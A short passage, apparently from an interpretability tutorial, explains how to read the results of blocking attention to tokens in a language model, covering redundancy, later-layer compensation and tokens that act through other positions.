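If the predicted change is large but blocking has little effect, other tokens may carry the same information, or later layers may offset the change or be insensitive to it. Blocking several related tokens together can reveal redundancy. If the predicted change is small at the answer's position but blocking the token everywhere has a large effect, the token probably acts through other positions, as the first "Ada" does. Blocking attention to the token from one position at a time can show which positions use it.
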